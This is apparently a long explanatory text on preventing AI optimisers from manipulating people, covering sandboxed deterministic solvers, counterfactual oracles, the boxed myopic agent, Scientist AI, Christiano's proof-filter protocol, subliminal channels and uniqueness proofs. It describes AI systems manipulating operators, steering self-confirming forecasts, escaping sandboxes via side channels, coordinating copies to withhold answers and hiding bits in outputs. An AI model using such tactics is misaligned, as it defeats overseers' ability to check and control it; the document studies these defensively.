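If the company can't avoid scoring people's reactions, it might try to keep the solver from learning how people react. *Side-channels* (Dalrymple, 2022), a short post, argues that this is more feasible than it sounds. An output side channel carries information or influence from a computation to the outside world. An input side channel carries information about the outside world into the computation that its designers didn't supply. Dalrymple accepts that output side channels are very hard to close, and that even a computation's official output may affect human minds in ways that are hard to avoid or even notice. But he thinks engineers can close the input side channels.

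His argument relies on determinism. A deterministic program computes a mathematical function f, and f(x) is the same wherever and whenever a computer correctly evaluates it. If a control room with a trusting crew and one with a suspicious crew send the solver the same input x, both will receive the same schedule, f(x). The solver can't adapt its output to a difference that doesn't appear in its input. For a solver that learns from data, training is part of the computation, so the training data count as input too.

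Dalrymple sets two conditions. First, developers must use only inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition because they depend only on the rules. Simulated collisions between randomly shaped objects are more useful for engineering but reveal a little more about our world. Second, the program must run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that has error-correcting memory and no clock, network connection or source of randomness. He does not expect AI developers to meet either condition by default.

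### Objections to the sandbox

Commenters on the post objected that even a deterministic program can learn something about its computer. Computers round off decimal numbers, so adding a list in a different order can give a slightly different total. If eight processor cores each add up part of a list, the rounding errors may reveal that there were eight. Dalrymple replied that such binary arithmetic is probably common to most civilisations that build computers, so it reveals little about ours. He agreed that engineers should filter out some details that differ between manufacturers. One commenter still objected that each design choice adds a few bits of information, and that nobody knows how many bits an AI system would need.

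These clues are about the processor, so the solver can't learn from them what a control-room operator finds reassuring. They matter mainly because they might help a very capable program break out of the sandbox and reach other information.

Another objection is that modern processors have flaws that let a program read data it should not have access to. Dalrymple replied that these attacks need a clock or some other source of nondeterminism, which the sandbox would remove. A commenter doubted that anyone could remove every such source, since a program might improvise a clock from some physical quirk of the memory chips. Neither could prove their case. Both accept that a truly deterministic program could not obtain data this way, but they disagree about how well engineers can enforce determinism.

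Large AI systems also train on many processors at once, and small differences in timing can change the result. Engineers can enforce a fixed order, but some processors will then sit idle waiting for others. Dalrymple expects no noticeable slowdown compared with the best current methods for large-scale training, which he says already avoid this nondeterminism. He also points out that blockchain contracts have to run deterministically so that every computer on the network agrees on the result.

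Finally, hardware sometimes fails. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, so that the program no longer computes f. Dalrymple cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in high-performance computers. He estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of faults in the whole training run is between 0.0002 and 0.06, so there would probably be none. A run a hundred times as long could expect up to six. Even then, a randomly flipped bit carries no useful information about human psychology. This is a strong reply, and it makes hardware faults the least worrying of the objections.

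### What scheduling data reveal about people

The condition on inputs is harder for a grid company to meet than the condition on the sandbox, because maintenance data reveal facts about people. Limits on working hours show that crews get tired, and electricity demand shows when people in the region sleep, cook and go on holiday. The company can replace names with numbers and delete free-text notes, old explanations and records of who approved what. It can't remove the limits on hours, because the solver needs them to produce a legal schedule.

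The remaining data are enough to infer something about people's routines, but probably very little about how they respond to a paragraph of text. A solver trained only on such data would have trouble writing any explanation, let alone a persuasive one. It might still learn which schedules crews tend to follow if its data include past delays.

Keeping the solver ignorant also conflicts with other ways of making schedules safer. A simulation that includes compliance gives the solver a model of the staff, and so does a world model that lists what the crew might do, if the solver can access it. The company could show the world model only to the verifier, but the solver can still learn up to one bit about it each time the verifier accepts or rejects a candidate schedule, or up to a thousand bits from a thousand candidates. Much of this would concern voltages and deadlines, but some could concern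 the crew.

### General language models as solvers

These precautions help little if the company uses a general language model as its solver. Such a model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including sales pitches, political speeches and psychology textbooks. Dalrymple names CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages, as an example of data that nobody selected with his condition in mind. A sandbox can keep the model from getting new information about the outside world, but its training has already given it a great deal of information about people, and the persuasion experiments show that it can use this information. When ARIA dropped its plan for specialised AI systems, it also gave up a chance to keep such information out of the solver.

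A general model may also bring habits from its earlier training. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants. If the grid company then asks such a model for the cheapest schedule and scores the result by formula, the model may still explain the schedule in the agreeable tone that earned good ratings when an earlier developer trained it, even though the company's formula gives it no incentive to do so.

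People's reactions can also matter to a task when the score doesn't include them. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes an AI agent that pressured a real software maintainer to approve malicious code while it was trying to solve a cybersecurity exercise. That agent had open internet access, which a company has no reason to give a scheduling program.

The company could use a language model to help managers turn their requirements into a formula, and a conventional solver with no knowledge of people to search for the schedule. The language model would still influence what the formula counts and leaves out, so engineers would have to read the formula before using it. Reading it is easier than judging a new schedule every month, because they can reuse the formula for years.

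## Removing the incentive with counterfactual oracles and sealed episodes

A company can often score a schedule by formula, which gives the solver no incentive to steer anyone. But if the grid company asks how much overtime next month's work will need, no formula can score the answer. The company has to compare it with the overtime actually worked, which depends partly on how managers react to the answer. A system rewarded for accuracy can then score higher by giving an answer that leads managers to make it true.

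An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two safer kinds. One can only choose from a short list of answers. The other, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give long answers but earns a reward only when nobody reads them.

### How the oracle earns its reward

Suppose the company asks the oracle to predict next month's overtime, F, and the oracle answers o. Before anyone sees the answer, a random draw decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding the answer an *erasure*, E, and give it a small probability, say 5%.

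If there is no erasure, the company shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then reads the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the month is over, looks up the actual overtime and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If m is the expected value of F, the expected score is

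−Var(F) − (m − o)²

The oracle can't reduce the first term, the variance of F, by changing an answer that nobody reads, so it does best by answering m. Other proper scoring rules come from any smooth, strictly convex function g:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

The expected score is then the height at m of the line tangent to the curve g at o. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

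With the erasure included, the expected reward is

E(R) = Pr(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

Pr(E) is constant, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The oracle maximises its reward by answering E(F | E), the expected overtime given that nobody reads the prediction.

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for manipulating its readers. Suppose an answer would persuade the operator to connect the oracle to the internet, where it could falsify the overtime records. If the operator reads that answer, the reward is already fixed at zero. If the answer is erased, nobody reads it, and it scores badly for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst about the oracle's abilities. In their model, at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's release. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer because release brings the highest reward, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from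 release.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If the prediction became public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, the episodes in which nobody saw its prediction.

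Take the company whose unread profit is 6. Publishing a prediction p changes its profit to 4.2 + 0.6p.

| Published prediction | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 too low |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 too low |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | None |
| 15 | 13.2 | 1.8 too high |

A prediction of 10.5 is *self-confirming*, because publishing it leads to a profit of 10.5. It solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn to answer 10.5, which would be correct partly because it was published. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, which is correct if nobody reads it and 1.8 too low if people do.

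The network's error therefore fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. More training would not help, since every published prediction is too low by 30% of the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the prediction. This gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

### When many predictions would come true

Each company in the experiment has only one self-confirming prediction, so an oracle rewarded for public accuracy would have no choice to make. Many real questions have more than one. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast would come true, and the oracle has to choose between them on some basis other than accuracy. It might favour whichever future is easiest to predict,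 since that raises its expected score, and Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable futures could be terrible for people.

A predictor can steer outcomes in this way without losing any accuracy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a counter that moves up or down by one each round. The chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the counter is below some target and 25% whenever it is above. The counter would then drift towards the target by half a step per round on average, covering 50 steps in about 100 rounds. An auditor who checked the forecasts against the results would find them calibrated.

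A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this, because it is rewarded only for forecasts that can't move the counter.

### Answers about a world where nobody read them

The drawback of this design is that the answer describes a different situation from the reader's. Armstrong conceded in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, that such an answer might not mean anything real to its readers. The difference hardly matters for a storm forecast, since storms don't react to forecasts, but it matters for overtime, which managers can change after reading the forecast. If the oracle predicts 900 hours, they may hire contractors and end up paying for only 400.

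Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards the assumption that nobody will read the answer as a basic flaw, because people who ask a question intend to read the answer. This is a good objection when the reader wants to know what will actually happen, but it is weaker when she is deciding whether to intervene. For example, a manager who learns that the work will need 900 hours of overtime unless something changes can decide whether to hire contractors.

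The quality of the answer also depends on what the company does during erasures. If managers respond to a hidden forecast by paying a consultant for another one, the oracle will learn to predict overtime in months when they have a consultant's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the scoring works when answers are hidden.

### Scoring a plan that nobody reads

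A company can't score a maintenance schedule the way it scores a forecast, because a crew can't carry out a schedule that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment after the answer is erased.

In *Contest*, Armstrong suggests a way round this for choosing research projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if there is an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing them. The funder can then ask the oracle which team it expects to do best. The grid company could similarly list 50 schedules that pass its checks and commit to carrying out one at random after an erasure. The oracle would predict the cost of all 50 and be scored on the one the crew carried out. In months without an erasure, managers would read the 50 predictions and choose a schedule.

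The random draw matters because, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting what some actions would lead to. If the company scored only the schedule its managers chose, the oracle could exaggerate the cost of the other 49 and nobody would find out. Under the random draw, its predictions don't affect which schedule gets tested. But the oracle now only compares schedules, so somebody else has to find 50 good ones among 2.4 quadrillion.

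A counterfactual oracle also learns slowly. With one question a month and a 5% chance of erasure, the company would score about six answers in ten years. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions within one erasure and reward the oracle with the sum of its scores. Asking 200 questions a month would produce about 1,200 scored answers in that time, though answers from the same month would share weather and staff.

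The company could instead ask the oracle to predict the schedule its planners would write. After an erasure, the planners would write one without help, and a program would measure how closely the prediction matched it. The company would get roughly what its planners would have produced, but sooner. A reader of *Contest* proposed something similar for research, asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum.

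Another reader asked what would happen if a different AI system wrote some of those posts in order to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would reproduce the manipulation, despite having no incentive to manipulate anyone. The proposer suggested predicting a private forum instead, one that only a trusted team could use. A third commenter feared that people could chain oracles together, with each predicting the next one's output, and so relay messages from a hostile system decades in the future. The discussion led to the partial remedy of not using oracles for N days after an erasure involving a forecast N days ahead. This breaks the chain, but a single forecast can still contain harmful text.

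All of these schemes need a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate, because that system still receives the erased answers. Subtracting a predicted number from a measured one takes a few lines of code. Comparing two schedules that include written explanations might require a language model, and an answer written to confuse that model could earn a high score. The person who posed the forum question acknowledged this risk and suggested falling back on a simpler comparison if the model proved insecure.

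### Asking more than one oracle

After an erasure, a manager who still wants the forecast may ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle would anticipate that people will read the second one's answer, and would predict the results. Rubi and Johannes point out that rewording the question and asking again causes the same problem.

The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose two investment firms each have a counterfactual oracle and erase its answers at different times. Both ask about the company whose profit is 6 when nobody reads a prediction, and the first firm publishes that figure. When the second firm has an erasure, the public still sees the first firm's 6, so the profit is 7.8 and the second oracle learns to predict that. When the first firm has its next erasure, the public sees the second firm's 7.8, so the first oracle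 learns to predict 8.88. The predictions continue through 9.53 and 9.92 towards the self-confirming prediction of 10.5, even though each oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

Rubi and Johannes describe this process for two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices. The firms could avoid it by hiding both answers on the same occasions, but competitors may not want to coordinate. Predicting a world in which oracles are impossible would also avoid it, but nobody knows how to train a system to do that, and for some questions that world would be too different from ours for the answers to be useful.

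### What training produces

The derivation shows which answers earn the highest reward, but it doesn't show that a trained system will give them. A commenter on *Contest* objected to arguments that infer a trained system's behavior from the best way to earn a reward, and wanted evidence about which systems training selects.

Random erasures offer some protection because the draw comes after the answer, so the oracle can't give careful answers only when they will be scored. Historical records don't offer this protection. They contain no cases in which the system's own predictions affected the outcome, so, according to Rubi and Johannes, it is unclear how a system trained on them will behave once its predictions do. But random erasures don't reliably catch rare deviations. If a system with some other aim gives one manipulative answer, there is a 95% chance that people will read it and it won't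 be scored.

Predicting a world without readers doesn't prevent such aims either. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person may choose an answer that impresses their friends, even though the question is about a fictional world. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores all effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but they say it is unlikely to arise by default and they don't know how to make it more likely.

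Armstrong and O'Rourke also require each episode to be self-contained, so that the oracle treats each question separately. If it instead tried to maximise its total reward over several years, it would gain from making future months easier to predict. It could use this month's published answer to persuade the company to repeat the same schedule every month, and then score well whenever a later answer was erased.

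### Harm without an incentive

A counterfactual oracle that works as intended can still give harmful answers. Suppose it correctly predicts that a parts supplier will barely survive the year if nobody reads the prediction. If the supplier's customers then read the prediction, they may take their business elsewhere and bankrupt the supplier. The oracle isn't rewarded for causing the bankruptcy or for preventing it, because its reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after people read the answer.

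An accurate list of the grid's weakest points would be just as useful to an attacker as to the company, whatever the oracle's incentives. Without the incentive, the oracle doesn't search for answers with harmful effects on readers. Answers can still cause harm without such a search, so the company has to decide which questions to ask and who may see the answers.

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a boxed myopic agent, or BoMAI, whose setup lets a person read its answers but delays their effect on the outside world. An operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, gives it tasks and rewards its answers. The agent tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. If the operator leaves, the agent receives no reward for the rest of the episode, so it can't increase that episode's reward by affecting anything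 outside.

In some episodes a human explorer chooses the outputs so the agent can learn from them. Cohen avoided automatic exploration because a very curious agent might test dangerous actions to see whether they produced reward.

In the limit of many episodes, the agent is guaranteed to earn reward at least as well as the human explorer and to become "unambitious", meaning roughly that it does not seek power outside the room. Cohen suspects that the agent is unambitious from the start, but the proof covers only the limit. The proof also assumes that the room is sealed and that one of the agent's possible models of the world is correct.

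The agent also has to learn what determines its reward, which could be the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two are identical as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so the agent can't learn from ordinary experience which model is right. An agent with the second model might try to get someone to change the stored number after the door opens. The 2020 version of the proof addresses this with a "space requirements" assumption, which is roughly that models linking reward to events outside the room need more computer memory than a correct model that ignores those events. An agent that favours compact models will then eventually reject the models that depend on outside events. Cohen and his co-authors ran some tests of this assumption but did not prove it.

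The algorithm is impractical as written because it considers every possible sequence of actions, and an episode with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ such sequences. Cohen expects a faster search to replace this step, but accepts that someone would have to check whether the faster version was still safe.

The main objection, which Wei Dai argued in a comment, is that an agent of this kind would manipulate the mind of the operator inside the room to get the maximum reward if it could. He also imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent does better by saying no, because an operator who goes to hospital stops giving rewards. Cohen agreed that the agent's real task would be to give answers that sound plausible to the operator. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the related criticism that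 users would get answers that look good instead of answers that are good.

Cohen replied that once people have established the agent is safe, they can adjust the set-up until the two coincide. He also outlined a version in which the operator reads the answer and then must predict the result of a randomly chosen experiment before leaving. The agent's reward depends on how accurate that prediction later proves. With a crude scoring rule, the agent could advise the operator to predict that every experiment will fail, since most do. Cohen thought a better rule would encourage accurate and understandable information, but he expressed little confidence in the idea.

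The operator eventually leaves with the answer. Suppose the answer is a maintenance schedule that earned a high reward because its explanation played down a thin safety margin. The agent gains nothing from what the crew does with the schedule, but the crew will still follow a schedule chosen to please the operator. Running the verifier before the operator leaves would not correct the operator's false impression of the safety margin. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because no reader's opinion affects its reward. BoMAI can handle tasks that only a person can judge, but it has an incentive to influence that person.

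### Scientist AI

More recently, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have tried to develop a predictor that has no aims, a design they call Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early account of the design, acknowledges that an oracle's answers affect the world through the people who use them, and can do so even if the oracle only tries to predict correctly.

In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues separate the predictor from the program that decides what to publish. The predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. Developers are not allowed to reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its published answers. It still learns to predict those effects by answering questions of the form "what will happen if we publish q?"

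The publishing program then looks for a value of q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate for question y given the information x, and "do" marks publication as an action that the program takes. The published number should therefore still be correct after people have reacted to it. In the example of the 26 companies, a counterfactual oracle would answer 6 and this system would answer 10.5. Its answer is more accurate for readers but also influences them more, since it raises the company's profit by 4.5 instead of 1.8. The system has no reward for raising profits, but its readers are no less affected by what it publishes.

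If several values satisfy the equation, the publishing program must choose among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none satisfies it, the program can pick the value that comes closest. A guardrail also withholds any answer that would raise the predicted log-odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. For example, if publishing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail set at 0.5 would block it.

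The guardrail can protect readers directly if designers define harm to include effects on readers. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harm include persuading operators to disable monitoring. But, as with any specification, the guardrail could let through an output whose harm isn't listed, such as a forecast that merely makes the crew less careful.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

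Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort possible predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. To use made-up numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that both should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and training doesn't reward such errors for the harm they cause.

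This argument is more reassuring about a long campaign to escape human control than about a single slanted answer that leads an operator to approve a bad schedule. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper sets out requirements for a system that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. One requirement is that training must treat equally likely futures alike, which is hard to test from outside. This requirement also has gaps. In the counter example, it rules out steering towards +50 from both sides but not steering towards zero, because steering towards zero looks the same when up and down are swapped. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

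*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making predictors compete instead. Suppose each of two predictors earns its own accuracy score minus its rival's. If both give the same forecast, both earn zero, however predictable the outcome is. Neither gains from making the world easier to predict, because its rival would benefit just as much. The predictions would still be about the real world, but the company would need two predictors that do not cooperate.

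### Publishing a range

Heitzig wants to keep predictions that remain true after people read them, but stop the oracle from choosing among them. His oracle uses a fixed rule to report a range instead of a single number. For simple questions, the range runs from what would happen with no answer to the self-confirming value that repeated updating would reach. This assumes that people react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single value within it. For the company in the experiment, the range is 6 to 10.5. If investors react to the midpoint, 8.25, the profit will be 9.15, which is inside the range.

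The rule can still favour one outcome over another. Heitzig describes a start-up whose chance of success depends on what the oracle tells its founder and investors. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-confirming, but 80% is unstable, so a small change in expectations would push the chance towards 10% or 90%. Without any forecast, the chance is 40%. Updating from there leads down to 10%, so Heitzig's basic rule leaves out the two optimistic forecasts. A second version reports the full range of self-confirming forecasts, 10% to 90%, which favours none of them but gives the founder very little information. Whoever chooses the version for the oracle also affects what the founder and her investors will expect.

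## Requiring a unique answer

A fixed rule determines which range Heitzig's oracle reports. Designers can apply the same idea to plans and proofs. If only one output can pass the checks, an optimizer can't steer anybody by choosing among passing outputs, whatever its incentives and however much information it has about people.

### Christiano's protocol

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) develops an early version of this idea for an AI system that is hostile to people and far more intelligent than they are. Its owner wants a proof of some theorem. An automatic filter can check whether a proof is valid, but reading the proof would be dangerous because even a valid one could contain a threat or a manipulative message. Christiano's filter therefore withholds the proof and reports only whether it is valid.

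The owner has leverage because the AI system cares more about being released, to a place where it can't affect people, than about harming them. The owner creates a new copy for each question, releases it if the filter reports "yes" and destroys it if the filter reports "no". In a more realistic variant, the system's only goal is for somebody to press a reward button before a punishment button, and the owner presses one of them after each report.

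The questions come in two stages:

1. The owner asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the filter reports "yes".
2. The owner asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the answer is "no", the proof must begin with 1. The owner then finds the second bit in the same way, and continues to the end.

The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI system can't send information through the timing of its answer.

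Suppose, for example, that the shortest valid proofs are 1001 and 1100. The filter reports "no" for lengths one to three and "yes" for four. It then reports "no" for proofs beginning with 0, "yes" for 10, "yes" for 100 and "no" for 1000. After these eight questions, the owner knows that 1001 is a valid proof and has read nothing the AI system wrote.

A copy must give the filter a valid proof to get a "yes." It can deceive the owner only by withholding a proof, which leads to its destruction. If every copy does its best, the owner gets the shortest proof the system can find, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short. The commenter jimrandomh described the aim as removing every degree of freedom from the answer except correctness.

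A proof of n bits takes about 2n questions, n for the length and n for the bits. At ten minutes each, a 1,000-bit proof would take two weeks, and a proof of a trillion bits would take 38 million years. Christiano therefore sketches a faster method that needs only about 80 questions for a trillion bits, or 13 hours. The owner finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The filter then adds random constraints, each of which half of all possible proofs satisfy. If N valid proofs have the right length, k constraints leave about

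N / 2ᵏ

of them. Another 40 or so questions find the largest k at which the system can still produce a proof. By then only one or two proofs remain, and with some care the owner can make it very likely that there is just one. The filter can then release the whole proof, because the system had no other to offer.

### Copies that coordinate

The protocol fails if the copies coordinate to withhold proofs. A commenter, jsteinhardt, gave the example of copies that all aim for the numerically first valid proof that contains a harmful message. Each copy would submit that proof whenever it met the filter's condition, and otherwise submit nothing. Every "yes" would be accurate, but the owner would end up with the harmful proof. The faster method has the same weakness, because copies that stop producing proofs after a few constraints leave themselves many proofs to choose from.

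Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Christiano's post that each copy could work out what the others would do without communicating, because all of them are in similar situations.

Christiano and jimrandomh defended the protocol by arguing that a copy that withholds a proof gets the outcome it ranks lowest, and that nothing later copies achieve can make up for it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but here each copy would rather they all submit their proofs than all withhold them. The defence is sound if the copies have these preferences, but jimrandomh thought that very unlikely in practice. For example, an AI system might expect a successful takeover to let it undo its punishment.

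Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked why an owner who can make the system honest doesn't just ask for its shortest proof. Christiano replied that the owner can punish a lie only after detecting it. With the filter, the system can't falsely claim to have a proof, so the owner only has to discourage it from withholding one.

Two years later Wei Dai suggested that the copies might commit to cooperating before any of them had worked out whether it would gain or lose, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. Christiano answered that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme doesn't work. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* now includes a note that says the same and explains that the argument needs a proof of how a rational agent will behave, which nobody knows how to give.

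This failure matters less for an ordinary scheduling program, which doesn't reason about its copies. The grid company could ask such a program whether it can find a passing schedule below a given cost. With seventeen questions, the company could find the lowest cost to the nearest pound within a range of about £130,000. It could then identify the job in each position with at most 69 more questions in total, halving the list of candidates each time. The whole process would take about 14 hours. When a passing schedule exists, the program would fail to find one only if it ran out of time, and the company would then pay slightly more than necessary.

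The company could check a less trustworthy solver by running a conventional one alongside it. If the conventional solver found a cheaper schedule than the supposed minimum, the company would know that the other solver had missed or withheld one. Finding nothing cheaper would prove little, because the company presumably wanted the more capable solver to find schedules that conventional ones miss.

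### Digital signatures with only one valid form

Cryptographers have faced the same problem with digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that the sender uses a private key to compute from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the sender and that nobody has changed it. In many schemes, one message has a large number of valid signatures. A sender who can choose among 1,024 of them can hide a 10-bit message in that choice, and the signature will still pass the check.

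Simmons, who devised the prisoners' problem, called these hidden channels *subliminal*. In *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994), he dates his discovery of one in El Gamal, a widely studied scheme, to 1985. *Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* reports that one common family of schemes can carry from a few to about 256 hidden bits per signature.

Even a few hidden bits can matter. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union planned to place in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was supposed to report only whether a silo contained a missile. But one early design allowed it to hide a few bits in each signature, which could gradually reveal the silo's location and help the other side plan a first strike.

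*Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (Hartl, 2018) states that the general condition for closing the channel is that each message has only one signature that can pass the check. A procedure that always produces the same signature for a message isn't enough, because a dishonest signer can depart from it. Cryptographers call schemes that meet this condition unique or subliminal-free.

In the signature scheme EdDSA, an honest signer derives the signature from only the message and the private key, so signing the same message twice gives the same signature. But other signatures for that message would also pass the check, and a checker without the private key can't tell whether the signer followed the procedure. Hartl examined several ways to prevent hidden messages in EdDSA and concluded that none was viable in practice. One of his test cases was a power grid whose sensors sign frequent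 measurements, which would give a compromised sensor many chances to send a few hidden bits.

The grid company would make the same mistake if it relied on its solver being deterministic. Somebody could alter the solver to produce a different schedule, and the verifier would still accept that schedule if it passed the checks. To remove the choice, the company has to make the verifier reject every schedule except one.

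A trusted program can sometimes remove the choice after the answer is produced instead. In *Subversion-resilient signatures*, Ateniese, Magri and Venturi designed a "firewall" that cleans each signature before it leaves the sender's system, using only public information. It works for schemes in which anyone can turn a valid signature into a random valid signature for the same message. Unique signatures are a special case, because each message has only one valid signature.

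### Proving that no other answer exists

Christiano's copies can mislead the owner because a filter that can check a proof can't check that no proof exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* avoids this by asking the AI system to prove that its answer is both correct and unique. If φ(x) means that output x meets the specification, the verifier needs a proof of two statements:

- φ(x) is true.
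- For every output y, if φ(y) is true, then y = x.

If only one answer is correct, the AI system can only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. The verifier must report at a fixed time and must discard the proof after checking it, since the system could have hidden a message in the proof.

Some tasks meet this requirement easily. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so the only correct way to list the prime factors of 91 in increasing order is 7 and 13. Mathematicians have proved uniqueness for all such numbers, so a verifier only has to multiply the factors and confirm that each is prime.

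More than one maintenance schedule can pass the checks, but the company can add a rule that leaves only one. It could ask for the cheapest passing schedule and, if several cost the same, the one that comes first when sorted by job number. Even an exact optimum can need such a tie-break, as in the test problem stein27. The company would also have to write the explanation with a trusted template, because there are many correct ways to describe the same schedule in ordinary language.

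A fixed tie-break could still treat people unfairly. If the northern district's jobs have the lowest numbers, its equipment may go out of service first every month. A trusted program could renumber the jobs at random each month before the solver starts. The answer would then depend on the random numbering, but the solver still couldn't influence it.

### Sorting equivalent plans into one form

Some of the differences between passing schedules don't affect the work, so the company can remove them without proving that the schedule is unique. A *canonical form* is one agreed representative for each group of equivalent outputs. A trusted program c converts outputs to this form if

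c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent.

For the maintenance schedule, the program could set every start time to nine in the evening, list the jobs in a fixed order within each night and delete any comments in the file. Setting the start times removes the 80 bits that the solver could have hidden in the minutes. If the crew does two jobs a night and the order within a night doesn't matter, sorting each pair removes another ten bits. In the unit commitment example, the program could give the first of the five schedules to the lowest-numbered generator, and so on, which would reduce 120 versions of the plan to one.

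The verifier must check the schedule after sorting and rounding, because rounding a start time could break a limit on working hours. The company also has to be right about which schedules are equivalent. If one of the two jobs in a night is noisy and near a hospital, their order matters, and sorting by job number may put the noisy job at midnight.

For some kinds of output, no program can find the canonical form. If the AI system's output is itself a computer program, for example, no general method can decide whether two versions always behave the same way.

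### A box that answers questions about the plan

Where sorting is impractical, the company can keep the verified output in a sealed box and let people only ask questions about it. Somebody must prove that each permitted question q gets the same answer for all equivalent outputs:

If x and y are equivalent, then q(x) = q(y).

The crew could ask which two jobs to do tonight or which lines will be out of service on Tuesday, but not which row of the file lists job 7, because the row could differ between equivalent schedules. The box never has to find a canonical form, since its answers are the same for every equivalent schedule.

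A small trusted program has to answer the operators' questions using a schedule that can no longer change. If the solver answered them, it could adapt its replies to whoever was asking. The operators also need to ask about the whole month before they approve the schedule. Otherwise they might not learn until the night of a job that it needs the spare transformer that the neighbouring company borrowed.

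The box has little advantage over sorting for the maintenance schedule, because sorting is easy. It would be more useful for a control program written by the AI system, where operators need to know the next action but don't need to read the code. Neither method limits the solver's choice among schedules that lead to different work. In this example, about 41 bits of that choice remain after sorting, and the company would need a proof of uniqueness or some other limit on the solver to remove them.

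### The cost of a proof

A single passing schedule proves that the jobs can be done, but proving that it is the only one requires ruling out every alternative. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested asking the AI system to prove that its answer was the shortest. The filter would check this proof but not release it. Christiano doubted that such a proof would usually be short enough to check, however intelligent the system was. He thought the general question probably depended on whether P equals NP, the unsolved problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

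If the cost and safety of each job depend only on which jobs the crew has already finished, a program can find the cheapest order of 20 jobs by considering about a million sets of finished jobs (2²⁰) and keeping the cheapest way to reach each. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds. With 60 jobs there are about 10¹⁸ sets, too many for this method to be practical.

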